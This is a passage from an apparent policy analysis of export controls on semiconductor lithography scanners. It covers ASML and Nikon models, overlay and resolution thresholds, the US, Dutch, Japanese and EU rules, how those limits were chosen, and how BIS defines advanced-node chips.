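The limit applies to a "maximum" overlay value, a term that better describes the upper bound a manufacturer guarantees than the best result from a test. At its guaranteed 1.6 nm, the 1980Di belongs in the middle tier, but at the 1.2 nm that ASML demonstrated, it would fall under 3B001.f.1 and need a licence for any customer in China.

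The next table classifies individual models using the manufacturers' figures for NA and single-machine overlay. A dash means the figure does not affect the result.

| Model | NA | MRF | Single-machine overlay | US entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE series (EUV) | – | – | – | 3B001.f.1 |
| ASML NXT:2100i | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 0.9 nm | 3B001.f.1 |
| ASML NXT:2050i | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 1.0 nm | 3B001.f.1 |
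| ASML NXT:1980Di | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 1.6 nm | 3B993.f.1 |
| ASML NXT:1965Ci | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 2.5 nm | 3B991 |
| Nikon NSR-S636E (immersion) | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | decides the entry | 3B001.f.1, 3B993.f.1 or 3B991 |
| ASML NXT:1470 (dry) | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | – | 3B991 |
| Nikon NSR-S322F (dry) | 0.92 | 52.4 nm | – | 3B991 |

Two of ASML's models are 0.1 nm away from a stricter classification. The 1980Di would move up to 3B001.f.1 if its guaranteed overlay fell from 1.6 to 1.5 nm, and the 1965Ci would enter the middle tier at 2.4 nm. The limits have two decimal places but ASML's published specifications have one, so a listing of 1.5 nm would not show whether a machine meets the stricter limit, which requires an exact specification of 1.50 nm or less.

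The 1965Ci has the same resolution as the most advanced immersion scanner in the table, but it falls outside both overlay tiers. The MATCH Act would remove this difference in treatment by restricting immersion scanners regardless of overlay.

### How the middle tier combines performance with end use

For a machine made in the Netherlands or Japan, a place on the American list is not enough to require an American licence. The machine also has to be subject to American jurisdiction. Under the ordinary de minimis rule for China, a foreign-made scanner is outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains a special rule for the middle tier that lowers this share to zero, so a single controlled American component is enough. The special rule applies only when all of these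 conditions hold:

- The scanner meets the resolution and overlay limits of 3B993.f.1.
- Its buyer will use it to develop or produce advanced-node logic chips.
- The country that first exported it does not have this equipment on its own control list.

The rule therefore applies to machines that meet its performance criteria, but only when they are shipped for certain end uses. Whether it applies also depends on the definition of an advanced-node chip, which is based partly on process node.

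For example, the Dutch list did not yet include the 1980i in early 2024. If ASML shipped one from the Netherlands to a Chinese factory making 14 nm logic chips, the special rule applied and ASML needed an American licence. The rule did not apply if the factory made 28 nm logic chips. It also did not apply if the factory made advanced memory, because the end-use condition covered only logic.

Once the Netherlands listed the machine in September 2024, no buyer met the third condition. The American rule therefore stopped applying because of a change in Dutch law, without any action by BIS.

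Nikon's immersion scanners, by contrast, could qualify for the exception from the start if exported from Japan. In a footnote to an earlier version of the same rule, BIS recognised that Japan had listed "ArF-wet" (argon fluoride immersion) lithography equipment on 23 July 2023, three months before BIS created the special rule. The rule was written in general terms, but in practice it targeted a gap in the Dutch list.

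The exception originally applied if the exporting country had "a commodity" on an export control list. Read literally, this meant a country could meet the condition by listing almost anything. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the phrase to "this commodity" to make clear that the country must list the scanner itself. It also updated the footnote because companies had asked which countries had such controls.

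### American jurisdiction over the strictest tier

In December 2024, BIS also extended its jurisdiction over foreign machines that meet the 3B001.f.1 limits. Under the new rule, a scanner bound for China can fall under the EAR because of a single chip inside it, if the plant that made the chip used certain American technology or equipment. BIS considers such equipment so common that exporters should presume any chip was made with it. A modern scanner contains many chips, so the rule can reach practically every machine in the tier.

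BIS then exempted most of the shipments that this rule would have affected. Exporters need no American licence under the rule if they are in a listed partner country, such as the Netherlands or Japan, or in a country with equivalent controls. Companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country do not qualify. ASML can therefore ship an NXT:2050i from the Netherlands with only a Dutch licence. BIS could bring these machines back under American licensing by changing its list of countries.

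This arrangement differs from the special rule for the middle tier. The new rule applies to a 3B001.f.1 machine going to any destination in China, whatever the buyer makes, but for a 3B993.f.1 machine the use or the user always matters.

### The Dutch, Japanese and European lists

The other governments have used similar measurements but attached different conditions to them. The table gives the main changes in order.

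| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Lists argon fluoride immersion equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Lists immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| October 2023 | United States | Adds the tiers up to 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds the 1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Moves the tier from 1.50 to 2.40 nm to 3B993 |
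| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds certain measuring and inspection equipment |
| November 2025 | European Union | Lists EUV, and immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less |

Exporting EUV scanners already required a Dutch licence before these changes. The Dutch order of September 2023 added the more advanced immersion scanners, which for ASML meant the NXT:2000i and later models. The order's overlay limit matches that of the strictest American tier.

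The Netherlands and the United States now treat the 1980i differently. The Netherlands requires a licence for the machine whatever the buyer will produce, and considers the intended use only when it decides the application. In the United States, whether a licence is needed at all depends partly on the use or the user. Exporting a 1980i to a 28 nm factory therefore requires a Dutch licence but might not require an American one under 3B993. The Dutch requirement covers more sales, but this does not mean that the Netherlands refuses more of them.

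BIS describes Japan's entry as applying to immersion equipment for all regions and does not mention an overlay limit. If that description is accurate, a Nikon immersion scanner needs a Japanese licence whichever American entry it would fall under.

The EU list now applies the 1.50 nm limit in all member states but omits the middle tier, so the 1980i, with its overlay of 1.6 nm, still falls under Dutch national law. If the Netherlands withdrew its September 2024 extension, the EU list would not cover the machine, so the exception to the American special rule would no longer apply and BIS would regain jurisdiction over shipments to advanced logic factories.

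The Dutch measure of April 2025 covers equipment that factories use to inspect wafers and measure patterns. Some of this equipment helps them correct overlay. BIS had added controls on similar equipment four months earlier. The Dutch measure did not change the scanner thresholds.

### Immersion scanners above 2.40 nm

The American rule of December 2024 kept immersion scanners with overlay above 2.40 nm in 3B991, without introducing a performance tier for them. But it made them subject to licensing for certain buyers, through a new Entity List label called Footnote 5. BIS initially gave this label to 16 organisations that it considered involved in China's production of advanced chips, or able to support it.

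For these buyers, the requirement depends on the exporter's nationality and on where the shipment starts, as well as on the machine. BIS set out several combinations, which have these results for two ASML models:

| Shipment to a Footnote 5 buyer | NXT:1980Di (3B993) | NXT:1965Ci (3B991) |
|---|---|---|
| ASML ships from the Netherlands | Not required | Not required |
| ASML ships from a country outside Country Group A:5 | Required | Not required |
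| A company based outside the partner countries ships from a country outside Group A:5 | Required | Required |

Country Group A:5 is a set of close US partners, wider than the list of exempt countries. The table shows only whether the Footnote 5 rule requires an American licence, and the Dutch requirement for the 1980Di is separate. Under the middle row, ASML could need an American licence for a machine held in a foreign warehouse but not for the same machine shipped from its Dutch factory. The bottom row matters mainly for resellers of used equipment, because ASML and Nikon are based in partner countries.

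In January 2025, BIS extended the jurisdictional part of this rule beyond the named organisations to any factory in China that the exporter knows is producing advanced-node logic or DRAM chips. This closed part of the gap left by the special de minimis rule, which had applied only to logic. Neither provision covers flash memory. BIS also widened the requirement for companies with Chinese parents, which had covered only 3B993 equipment. These companies now also need a licence to send a 3B991 scanner from any country to a Footnote 5 buyer.

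### Upgrades and measuring tools

A chipmaker that cannot buy a better scanner might improve one it already has. BIS added several entries to prevent this, starting with throughput upgrades in December 2024. It now lists any item designed or modified to raise throughput, in wafers per hour, by more than 1% on an EUV machine or a scanner in either controlled overlay tier. A 1980Di exposes 275 wafers an hour, so an upgrade designed to add three is covered.

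The 1% threshold applies to output "averaged over any time interval", so an item could also qualify by reducing downtime. If a new part raised a scanner's uptime from 97% to 98%, average output over a year would increase by slightly more than 1%. A replacement part that only restores the original performance would not qualify, although it might be controlled as a component specially designed for the machine. BIS added matching entries for software and technology because a manufacturer can improve productivity without changing any hardware.

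BIS uses throughput to control upgrades, but not to classify new machines. ASML could build a scanner with the same overlay as the 1965Ci and twice its speed, and it would still fall under 3B991. An upgrade that makes a controlled scanner 2% faster, however, is covered by 3B993. BIS thus recognises that throughput matters for production, but considers it only for scanners that already meet the other conditions.

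In January 2025, BIS extended the controls to items designed or modified to improve both the minimum resolvable feature and the dedicated chuck overlay of immersion scanners. Items that bring overlay to 1.5 nm or below fall under 3B001.f.6, and those that bring it to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm fall under 3B993.f.4.

These two new entries apply only to an item that does "all of the following", which means it must lower both the MRF and the overlay. Because K is fixed, the MRF falls only if the scanner gets a shorter wavelength or a lens with a higher NA. A package of better sensors and software could reduce overlay from 1.6 to 1.4 nm while leaving the MRF at 35.7 nm, and the entries, read literally, would not cover it. BIS wrote that the entries were meant for items that the existing controls on specially designed components and accessories do not cover, so those older controls might still apply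 to such a package. Even so, the literal text seems narrower than the purpose BIS described.

BIS also controls separate tools that help a factory correct its scanners. One entry covers stand-alone equipment that measures a wafer's shape before exposure and uses the result to improve overlay or focus. It applies to equipment for EUV scanners and immersion scanners with an NA above 1.3. This NA threshold is a more direct test for modern immersion lenses than the MRF formula. Another entry covers tools that measure overlay on product wafers to within 0.5 nm, if they can be built into the resist-processing line or can switch wavelength in less than 25 milliseconds. BIS linked both entries to multi-patterning.

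### Machines that print without a projected image

The thresholds for scanners do not apply to other kinds of lithography. Nanoimprint tools, such as Canon's, have no projection lens, so an exporter cannot calculate an MRF for them. BIS instead lists imprint equipment that can produce features of 45 nm or less. Since December 2024 it has also applied overlay limits, with tools better than 1.5 nm in 3B001.f.5 and tools from 1.5 nm up to 4.0 nm in 3B993.f.2. The 4.0 nm limit is looser than the 2.40 nm limit for scanners. Entry 3B001.f.5 gives its limit as "1.5" without a unit, but BIS makes clear in its explanation of the rule that the unit is nanometres.

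Electron-beam writers draw the pattern directly on the wafer with a focused beam instead of using a mask. The list covers those with a beam no wider than 15 nm or an overlay error below 27 nm. That overlay limit is 18 times as high as the one for the best scanners, so an overlay error that puts an electron-beam writer under control can leave a scanner uncontrolled.

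## Why regulate by performance, and how were the thresholds chosen?

To regulate by performance, a government has to choose a measurement, set a limit and revise it as technology changes. Governments do this mostly for practical reasons, several of which concern how little a seller may know about its customers.

### The case for performance thresholds

A seller can classify a scanner without investigating the buyer's factory. The October 2022 rules also included broad end-use controls, and companies commenting on them complained about having to investigate. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) that a supplier of components or materials may be several purchases removed from the factory and unable to find out what the factory makes. BIS accepted that this could be difficult for some exporters but considered the control too important to give up.

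An exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain listed equipment or materials will go into chip production in China but does not know whether the chips are advanced. A distributor that cannot trace all its stock needs a licence for the whole shipment, except any part it can show will not go into chipmaking. Some commenters warned that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese factory and reach different conclusions, which would put the more cautious one at a disadvantage.

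These complaints support performance thresholds only indirectly. Several of the companies wanted BIS to publish the names of the restricted factories, which would be an end-user control. But one commenter asked for new paragraphs in the control list identifying the equipment BIS had in mind, instead of a broad end-use control.

A shared threshold also puts competing suppliers under the same rule, at least in principle. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) that adopting the Wassenaar list lets American companies compete on equal terms with suppliers in other member countries. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found otherwise in *Export Controls* (2002), which describes two sales that American companies lost to European ones. In 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore sell a deposition machine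 to a Chinese research institute, which then bought a similar machine from the German company Aixtron. In 2001 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC cancelled an order with ETEC for a machine that writes mask patterns and bought one from Micronic in Sweden, because the American licence was taking too long. Commerce later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

A common threshold ensures that competitors have to apply for a licence in the same cases. They can still receive different decisions, because no Wassenaar member can veto another's sale.

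Allies can easily copy a technical limit. The United States copied the Dutch overlay limit of 1.50 nm in its October 2023 rule, and the EU added it to its list two years later. BIS moved its 2022 controls on chipmaking tools from a separate new entry into older ones. It said this would make compliance and enforcement easier, and that it expected other countries to adopt the controls formally.

End-use controls had not spread in the same way. One commenter pointed out that no ally had imposed similar controls on its own nationals. Allies may find a technical limit easier to adopt because they can do so without publicly taking a position on China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, did not mention China in her letter to parliament announcing the new controls, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023).

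The last argument concerns resale. A commenter warned BIS that Chinese chipmakers might sell part or all of a production line to a company that makes military products, and doubted that the US government could control equipment once it was in China. BIS replied that such transfers already required its authorisation, that equipment makers usually have staff at the factory, and that Chinese import certificates help officials notice diversion. A performance threshold makes it simple to determine whether a resold scanner is legally controlled, because its specifications are the same whoever owns it. Enforcing the control is harder because BIS still has to find out that the scanner has moved.

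### Objections and replies

A threshold describes a machine, but governments want to limit the chips that a factory makes with it. Graphien argues that the Dutch limit failed to do this, because China could still buy the 1980Di and use it to make 14 nm and even 7 nm logic chips. Graphien expected the American extension to 2.4 nm to work better, probably blocking 7 and 10 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM, though not 14 nm logic, which needs only double patterning. Graphien's criticism applies to the value chosen as much as to the method, since by its own account a change of 0.9 nm made overlay a much better proxy for the chips a factory can make.

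Thresholds can also restrict civilian production, which BIS addresses when it reviews licence applications. If the buyer's planned use would not need a licence under the end-use and end-user rules, officials consider the application case by case instead of applying the stricter review policy. A factory that makes ordinary chips may therefore still get a controlled machine, but it has to wait for a licence that BIS may refuse.

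A third objection is that thresholds go out of date. The usual reply is that governments can revise them, and Wassenaar members have reviewed their lists every year since 1996. But revisions can come late, as the history of the lithography limits shows, and their effects can be hard to see from the numbers.

### How the resolution limit moved from 500 nm to 45 nm

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). The Commerce Department told GAO that COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had essentially adopted a list based on outdated Cold War technologies and had struggled since then to update it in fast-moving fields such as electronics. Half of the proposals that members adopted for chipmaking equipment and materials between 1997 and 2000 relaxed or removed controls, while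 a third added new ones.

In early 2002 the resolution limit for lithography tools was 0.50 microns, or 500 nm. The table shows how far the industry had moved past that limit by listing the smallest feature size in commercial production. The figures come from the 2002 report and its successor, GAO's *Export Controls* (2008).

| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5,000 nm | 1,000 nm |
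| 1994–95 | 3,000 nm | 350 nm |
| 1997 | 800 nm | 250 nm |
| 1999 | 350 nm | 180 nm |
| 2001–02 | 180 nm | 130 nm |
| 2008 | 65 nm | 45 nm |

By 1999, Chinese factories were making chips with features smaller than 500 nm, largely with foreign equipment and foreign partners. GAO found that European, Japanese and American authorities were all licensing tools for China at least two generations more advanced than the threshold. (GAO counted each step down in feature size, such as from 350 to 250 nm, as one generation.) The threshold determined which sales needed a licence but had little effect on which ones went ahead.

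American officials applied a different, unwritten limit when deciding on licences. In March 2001 a Commerce under secretary and a Defense Department director told GAO that the government aimed to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced commercial production. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State later denied that this was the policy, but Commerce acknowledged in its detailed comments that it held certain exports to that level.

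A relative target like this moves with the industry, so it does not go out of date as a fixed number does. But exporters could not look it up, and companies told GAO that the lack of clear criteria made licensing decisions hard to understand. The policy also missed its target, since GAO judged that China's best factories were one generation behind or less. The United States was the only Wassenaar member that saw China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a concern, and even American officials rejected only 0.4% of equipment applications by value in fiscal years 1997 to 2000.

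In December 2002 Wassenaar members agreed to change the resolution limit from 500 to 350 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003) made the same change to US rules a year later. Lowering the number loosened the control, because fewer machines can print 350 nm features than 500 nm ones. American factories had reached 350 nm in the mid-1990s and Chinese ones in 1999, so the new limit was well behind the industry when it took effect.

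Thresholds for computers had the same problem. GAO noted in another 2002 report that the president had periodically changed the speed above which an exporter needed a licence, because computers kept getting faster. The BIS rule that lowered the lithography limit also raised a computer limit from 28,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second.

By early 2015, the control list set a resolution limit of 95 nm for lithography tools and also covered any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 245 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) changed these figures to 45 nm and 193 nm. BIS explained that lithography equipment had advanced, as had the feature size of militarily important chips, and that the new resolution limit also required the change in wavelength.

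For 193 nm scanners, the wavelength change mattered more. The old text listed all of them, whatever their resolution, because it covered wavelengths shorter than 245 nm. The new text lowered that limit to wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, so these scanners stayed on the list only if they met the resolution condition. No immersion scanner meets that condition at a K of 0.35, the value BIS used until October 2023. If K was already 0.35 in 2015, this update removed every immersion scanner from the strict part of the American list, and BIS brought many of them back only eight years later.

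Until 2015, regulators released older tools from the controls as newer ones appeared. Most changes since 2022 have instead tightened the controls. In 2023 BIS left the resolution limit at 45 nm but extended the controls to scanners that ASML had introduced years earlier. BIS tied these controls to the production of logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. Because that level is fixed, the threshold does not need to change whenever ASML launches a better machine, but it goes out of date when chipmakers learn to do more with machines below the threshold.

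### Foreign availability

Governments can also relax a control when buyers can get the equipment elsewhere. A foreign availability assessment examines whether enough comparable items are available from other sources to make the control ineffective. The Commerce Department can start one itself, and companies can request one.

In 2002 GAO found that the government had not completed a foreign availability assessment for chipmaking equipment since 1987. Companies had not asked for another because the last one had taken several years and was out of date when it appeared. They expected a prompt assessment would find the controls ineffective, since a chipmaker could buy everything it needed from non-American suppliers. The Commerce Department thought an assessment alone probably wouldn't lead to decontrol, because all the producers were in Wassenaar countries.

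The two sides meant different things by "foreign". American companies included German competitors, since losing a sale to one hurt the American company and still left the Chinese buyer with its machine. Commerce saw an allied supplier as a reason to negotiate with the ally. The same disagreement returned in 2022, when many companies objected that BIS had acted before other governments were ready to join.

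Commerce began to give foreign availability more weight after 2002, although without the formal assessment that GAO had recommended. GAO reported in 2008 that Commerce had cut a rule on military end uses in China from 47 items to 31, partly because of public comments on foreign availability. Commerce had also set up an office in 2006 to study availability.

Wassenaar members also took availability into account. In 2012 BIS removed a paragraph on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition tools, which use an electrically charged gas to help deposit thin films on a wafer. BIS explained that Wassenaar members considered the tools widely available, saw that factories used them overwhelmingly for consumer products, and saw no basis for controlling them when they controlled no other kind of deposition tool.

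The clearest case involving China concerns plasma etching tools. In 2015 BIS found that equivalent tools were available in China. The resulting rule kept the entry on the control list but made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. In October 2023 BIS reused the same paragraph of the list to control etching tools again, but only those with specific advanced features, including atomically precise tools that, according to BIS, only Wassenaar countries could supply.

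Performance limits were useful because they let BIS separate the etching tools that China could already get from those it could not. Without them, BIS would have had to either restrict all etching equipment, including tools China could make itself, or release all of it, including the advanced tools. For scanners, the equivalent test is whether China can build comparable machines in quantity.

BIS does not always treat availability as decisive. One commenter objected to restrictions on items for developing and producing the less advanced equipment in entries 3B991 and 3B992, arguing that the items were already widely available in China and that the controls would be ineffective even if allies joined. BIS replied only that it prioritized coordinating with other governments.

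### Lessons from drafting the 2022 entries

In October 2022 BIS created entry 3B090 for tools that deposit thin layers of metal. Companies soon pointed out that some of the entry's paragraphs covered much older equipment than BIS intended.

One paragraph covered chemical vapour deposition tools that could fill narrow gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void wider than 3 nm. A commenter told BIS that chipmakers had been depositing tungsten this way for more than two decades, at nodes of 90 nm and larger, and suggested deleting "or tungsten". BIS kept tungsten in the replacement entry but defined the covered tungsten processes more precisely.

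Another paragraph covered tools that could deposit a cobalt layer no more than 10 nm thick on top of a copper or cobalt wire. Factories had used such tools for more than a decade to make chips at mature nodes such as 65 nm. BIS agreed that the paragraph did not focus on advanced production and dropped it without a replacement.

Older tools could meet the limits in both paragraphs, although the very small number in each could easily make the paragraphs look like controls on advanced equipment. A threshold works only if the measurement differs between the tools a government wants to restrict and the ones it does not. Among immersion scanners, resolution does not distinguish these two groups.

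An entry can also be too narrow. One paragraph covered cobalt electroplating, which deposits metal with an electric current, but not electroless plating, which deposits it chemically. A commenter noted that chipmakers could use either method for the same advanced process, and BIS added electroless plating.

In its most general change, BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed" or a similar phrase in several paragraphs, because the old wording could unintentionally cover tools for older logic chips. The new wording excludes a tool that was not designed for an advanced process, even if a skilled chipmaker could use it for one.

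The word "designed" causes a different problem, because applying it requires establishing what the designer intended. In 2012, BIS replaced "designed" with "specified" in an entry for electronic oscillators, explaining that design intent becomes difficult to establish as time passes. A published specification is easier to check years later, when a machine may have been resold.

The scanner limits largely avoid this choice between words. An entry can safely refer to what a scanner is "capable of" printing because the MRF formula determines that value. The overlay figure depends more on how the manufacturer tests the machine, and earlier controls on machine tools show why the test matters.

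Until 2015 the list classified many machine tools by positioning accuracy, or how closely the tool reaches its target position. This created a loophole, because the measured result depended on how the manufacturer compensated for known errors. BIS and its Wassenaar partners switched to repeatability, or how closely the tool returns to the same position. Repeatability contains no systematic error to compensate for, and BIS described it as the best possible accuracy for a machine tool. Single-machine overlay is a similar choice because it is also close to the best the machine can do.

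A threshold also depends on the standard used to measure it. In 2012 BIS changed a limit for some machine tools from 6 to 4.5 microns because it had adopted a newer edition of the international standard for testing them. The smaller number was meant to express the correct accuracy under the new test. The American overlay definition does not cite a testing standard, so a change in test method could move a scanner across an unchanged limit.

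Even experts can misread an entry with several conditions. The entry covers a DUV scanner only if it meets both the resolution limit and the overlay limit. In November 2023, Graphien thought that the new K of 0.25 might ban every immersion scanner, including a model that ASML had not made for over a decade, which would be true if the resolution limit applied alone. Graphien suggested that a lithographer would have written the resolution condition as a maximum lens size. BIS later took a similar approach in its entry for wafer-measuring equipment.

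### How governments arrived at 1.50 and 2.4 nm

The Netherlands had restricted sales of EUV machines since 2019, so its talks with the United States and Japan in early 2023 were mainly about immersion scanners. The three governments reached an agreement at the end of January but released few details. In March, Schreinemacher told parliament that the Dutch controls would cover "the most advanced" immersion tools, DutchNews.nl reported. ASML did not expect a significant effect on its finances, because the controls covered only its most advanced technology.

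The Dutch government published the actual limit, 1.50 nm, in June. *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* (Van Gerven, 2023) states that the NXT:1980Di was the only ASML immersion scanner not covered. The press was already reporting in June that Washington was preparing to go further than the Dutch.

Shortly before BIS announced its new rules in October, Huawei launched a smartphone that reportedly contained a Chinese-made 7 nm chip. BIS then set its own limit at 2.4 nm, high enough to cover the 1980Di. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts that a handful of factories would lose access to the 1980 but that most Chinese customers could still buy it without a licence. Van Gerven concluded that Washington was restricting ASML's sales more than the Dutch government was willing to. The gap between 1.50 and 2.4 nm therefore resulted at least partly from a political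 disagreement about one product line.

The Dutch government narrowed this gap in September 2024 by requiring its own licence for the 1970i and 1980i. China's commerce ministry objected and accused the United States of coercing other countries into tightening their controls, according to van Gerven's *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (2024). On the day of the Dutch announcement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which added controls on semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items, consistent with those that partner governments had already imposed.

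This history suggests that officials started with a list of ASML's models and then looked for numbers that would separate them. The product specifications support this. The 1.50 nm limit misses the 1980Di by only 0.1 nm, and the 2.4 nm limit misses the older NXT:1965Ci by the same amount.

ASML publishes overlay to one decimal place, and at that precision each limit is as high as it could be without covering the next older model. A limit of 1.2 nm, like the limit of 1.5 nm, would have covered the NXT:2050i but not the 1980Di, but it would not have covered a new scanner with an overlay of 1.3 nm. Someone who wanted to restrict certain models and leave little room for new ones slightly less precise than those would have good reason to choose 1.5 and 2.4 nm.

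The limits might instead reflect what chipmakers need for a particular node. Graphien explains the second limit this way, writing that a single-machine overlay of about 2.5 nm matches the point at which multi-patterning on matched machines failed at the 7 nm node. ASML's scanner budget for a 7 nm process is also 2.5 nm. But a limit based on that budget would naturally include machines at exactly 2.5 nm, such as the 1965Ci, and BIS set the limit at 2.4 nm.

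One process figure, ASML's requirement for total on-product overlay at the 5 nm node, matches exactly at 2.4 nm. This is probably a coincidence, because a scanner that used the whole 2.4 nm would leave no allowance for errors from the rest of the process.

The American limit matches ASML's product range less closely than the Dutch one does. Van Gerven described the 1980Di as ASML's least advanced immersion scanner in 2023, which suggests that the 1965Ci was no longer a regular product. If so, the 2.4 nm limit covered every new immersion scanner ASML was selling, and the distinction between the 1980Di and the 1965Ci mattered mainly for older and second-hand machines. In that case, BIS could have set a higher limit with much the same effect on new sales.

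Officials have given only general reasons for the limits. BIS explained the October 2023 entry by saying that immersion equipment had advanced, that the features of advanced chips had become smaller, and that chipmakers need such equipment to reduce edge-placement error. These reasons justify measuring overlay, but they would apply equally to a limit of 1.3 or 2.0 nm. The Dutch minister cited security grounds, technological developments and the geopolitical context. Neither explanation confirms that officials fitted the limits to ASML's products. That conclusion is an inference from the specifications, and it is stronger for the 1.50 nm limit than for the 2.4 nm limit.

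## How does a control written by process node compare?

Unlike the overlay limits, a control by process node refers directly to the chips that a factory makes. In American law, such a control depends on the term "advanced-node integrated circuit", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in October 2023. The end-use controls and the rules on jurisdiction over foreign goods both use this definition. It can determine whether a shipment of a scanner needs a licence, though it doesn't affect how the scanner is classified.

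### What counts as an advanced-node chip

A chip is advanced if it meets any one of the criteria for its type. The table compares the original definition with the text in force in August 2026 in BIS's *Part 772*.

| Type of chip | October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less | Unchanged |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more | Unchanged |
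| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Non-planar transistors include FinFETs. A through-silicon via is a vertical connection that runs through one chip to reach another in the same stack.

An engineer with an electron microscope could check most of these criteria by cutting a chip open and looking at the shape of its transistors, counting its layers, or measuring a memory cell. The exception is "16/14 nm", which is a name rather than a dimension.

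### Why BIS had to define "node"

Node names used to follow chip dimensions more closely. Lin's 32 nm generation has a half pitch of 45 nm, or 1.4 times the number in its name. The process in Mack and Adel's example, roughly equivalent to the 5 nm node, has a half pitch of 14 nm, nearly three times the number in the node's name. Chipmakers also choose their own node names, and the label 16/14 combines the different names they gave to the same generation.

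The October 2022 rules used the phrase "technology node" without settling what it meant. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the phrase had no consistent technical meaning, and that techniques such as double patterning could let equipment intended only for larger features produce smaller ones. BIS agreed there was a problem. In its 2023 definition, it tied the phrase to the "Node Range" figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast of chip technology.

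BIS did not explain why it chose the 2016 edition of the roadmap. Using a dated edition does prevent later roadmaps and company marketing from changing what the law covers. If a chipmaker renamed its 14 nm process "17 nm", officials could still look for its place in the 2016 roadmap. But someone would have to judge where a real process belongs, which could be difficult if it combined features of two generations.

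The non-planar criterion avoids this problem for most advanced logic. If a FinFET chip and a planar chip are both sold as 22 nm, only the FinFET chip is advanced under the definition.

Another federal regulation, *Legacy semiconductor* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines legacy logic as the 28 nm generation or older, which for a planar transistor means a gate length of at least 28 nm. A planar 22 nm chip is therefore neither legacy under that regulation nor advanced under the EAR.

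### DRAM: from half-pitch to cell area

The original DRAM criterion looked like a node name, but it had a formula behind it. BIS adopted the roadmap's method of calculating the half-pitch from the size of a memory cell:

half-pitch = √(cell area / cell size factor)

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell where a word line, which selects a row of cells, crosses a bit line, which carries the data. The cell's area is the square of the half-pitch multiplied by a cell size factor of 8, 6 or 4, depending on how the designers arrange the cells. With a factor of 6 and a half-pitch of 18 nm, the area is 6 × 18², which is 1,944 nm² or about 0.0019 µm².

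The next table shows how much the factor matters.

| Cell size factor | Cell area at a half-pitch of 18 nm | Half-pitch of a 0.0026 µm² cell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0013 µm² | 25.5 nm |
| 6 | 0.0019 µm² | 20.8 nm |
| 8 | 0.0026 µm² | 18.0 nm |

A half-pitch limit could therefore miss some of the denser chips. A chip with a half-pitch of 20 nm and a factor of 4 has cells of 0.0016 µm². These are packed more tightly than the cells of an 18 nm chip with a factor of 6, but the 20 nm chip would not have met the 2023 criterion.

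In December 2024, BIS replaced the half-pitch with two direct criteria: a cell area below 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 gigabits per mm². According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), BIS made the change because chipmakers were increasing density by making cells more compact and stacking DRAM in three dimensions. The density criterion accounts for stacking because it divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. Eight stacked dies with only 0.05 gigabits per mm² each have a combined density of 0.40, which is above the limit.

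Read literally, the change released a few chips from control, though it should have released none, since BIS took both new thresholds from the roadmap's description of 18 nm DRAM. A chip with exactly the roadmap's 18 nm dimensions met the old criterion but neither of the new ones. Its cell area of 0.00194 µm² is not smaller than the threshold of 0.0019 µm², and its density of 0.288 equals the threshold it has to exceed.

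About six weeks later, BIS (2025) raised the cell area limit to 0.0026 µm², lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per mm² and added the criterion for through-silicon vias. BIS had found from production data that the roadmap's dimensions, which came from a theoretical model, did not fully cover the DRAM that factories were making at the 18 nm level. The December figures had therefore missed some high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use. BIS also corrected a note that gave density in gigabytes instead of gigabits, an eightfold difference.

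The new cell area is almost exactly what the old formula gives for 18 nm with a factor of 8. This may be a coincidence, since BIS said the number came from production data.

BIS called the change a technical correction in its announcement, but acknowledged in its explanation of the rule that the change extended the controls to DRAM factories the December definition had not covered. The definition of a legacy chip still uses the 18 nm half-pitch for DRAM. If the same formula applies there, a chip with a factor of 6 and cells of 0.0023 µm² has a half-pitch of 19.6 nm, which makes it legacy under that definition but advanced under the export controls.

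Since these revisions, BIS has used the name of a node only to control planar logic. For every other kind of chip, it uses the physical features of the chip, just as it uses those of the tool to control scanners.

### Why a scanner does not have a node

For some equipment, BIS can translate a process node into a measurable capability of the tool. BIS (2024) listed DRAM etching tools that can make deep holes less than 40 nm wide, because the capacitor in an advanced memory cell has to be that narrow. The hole becomes part of the finished chip, so its width indicates what kind of chip the tool can make.

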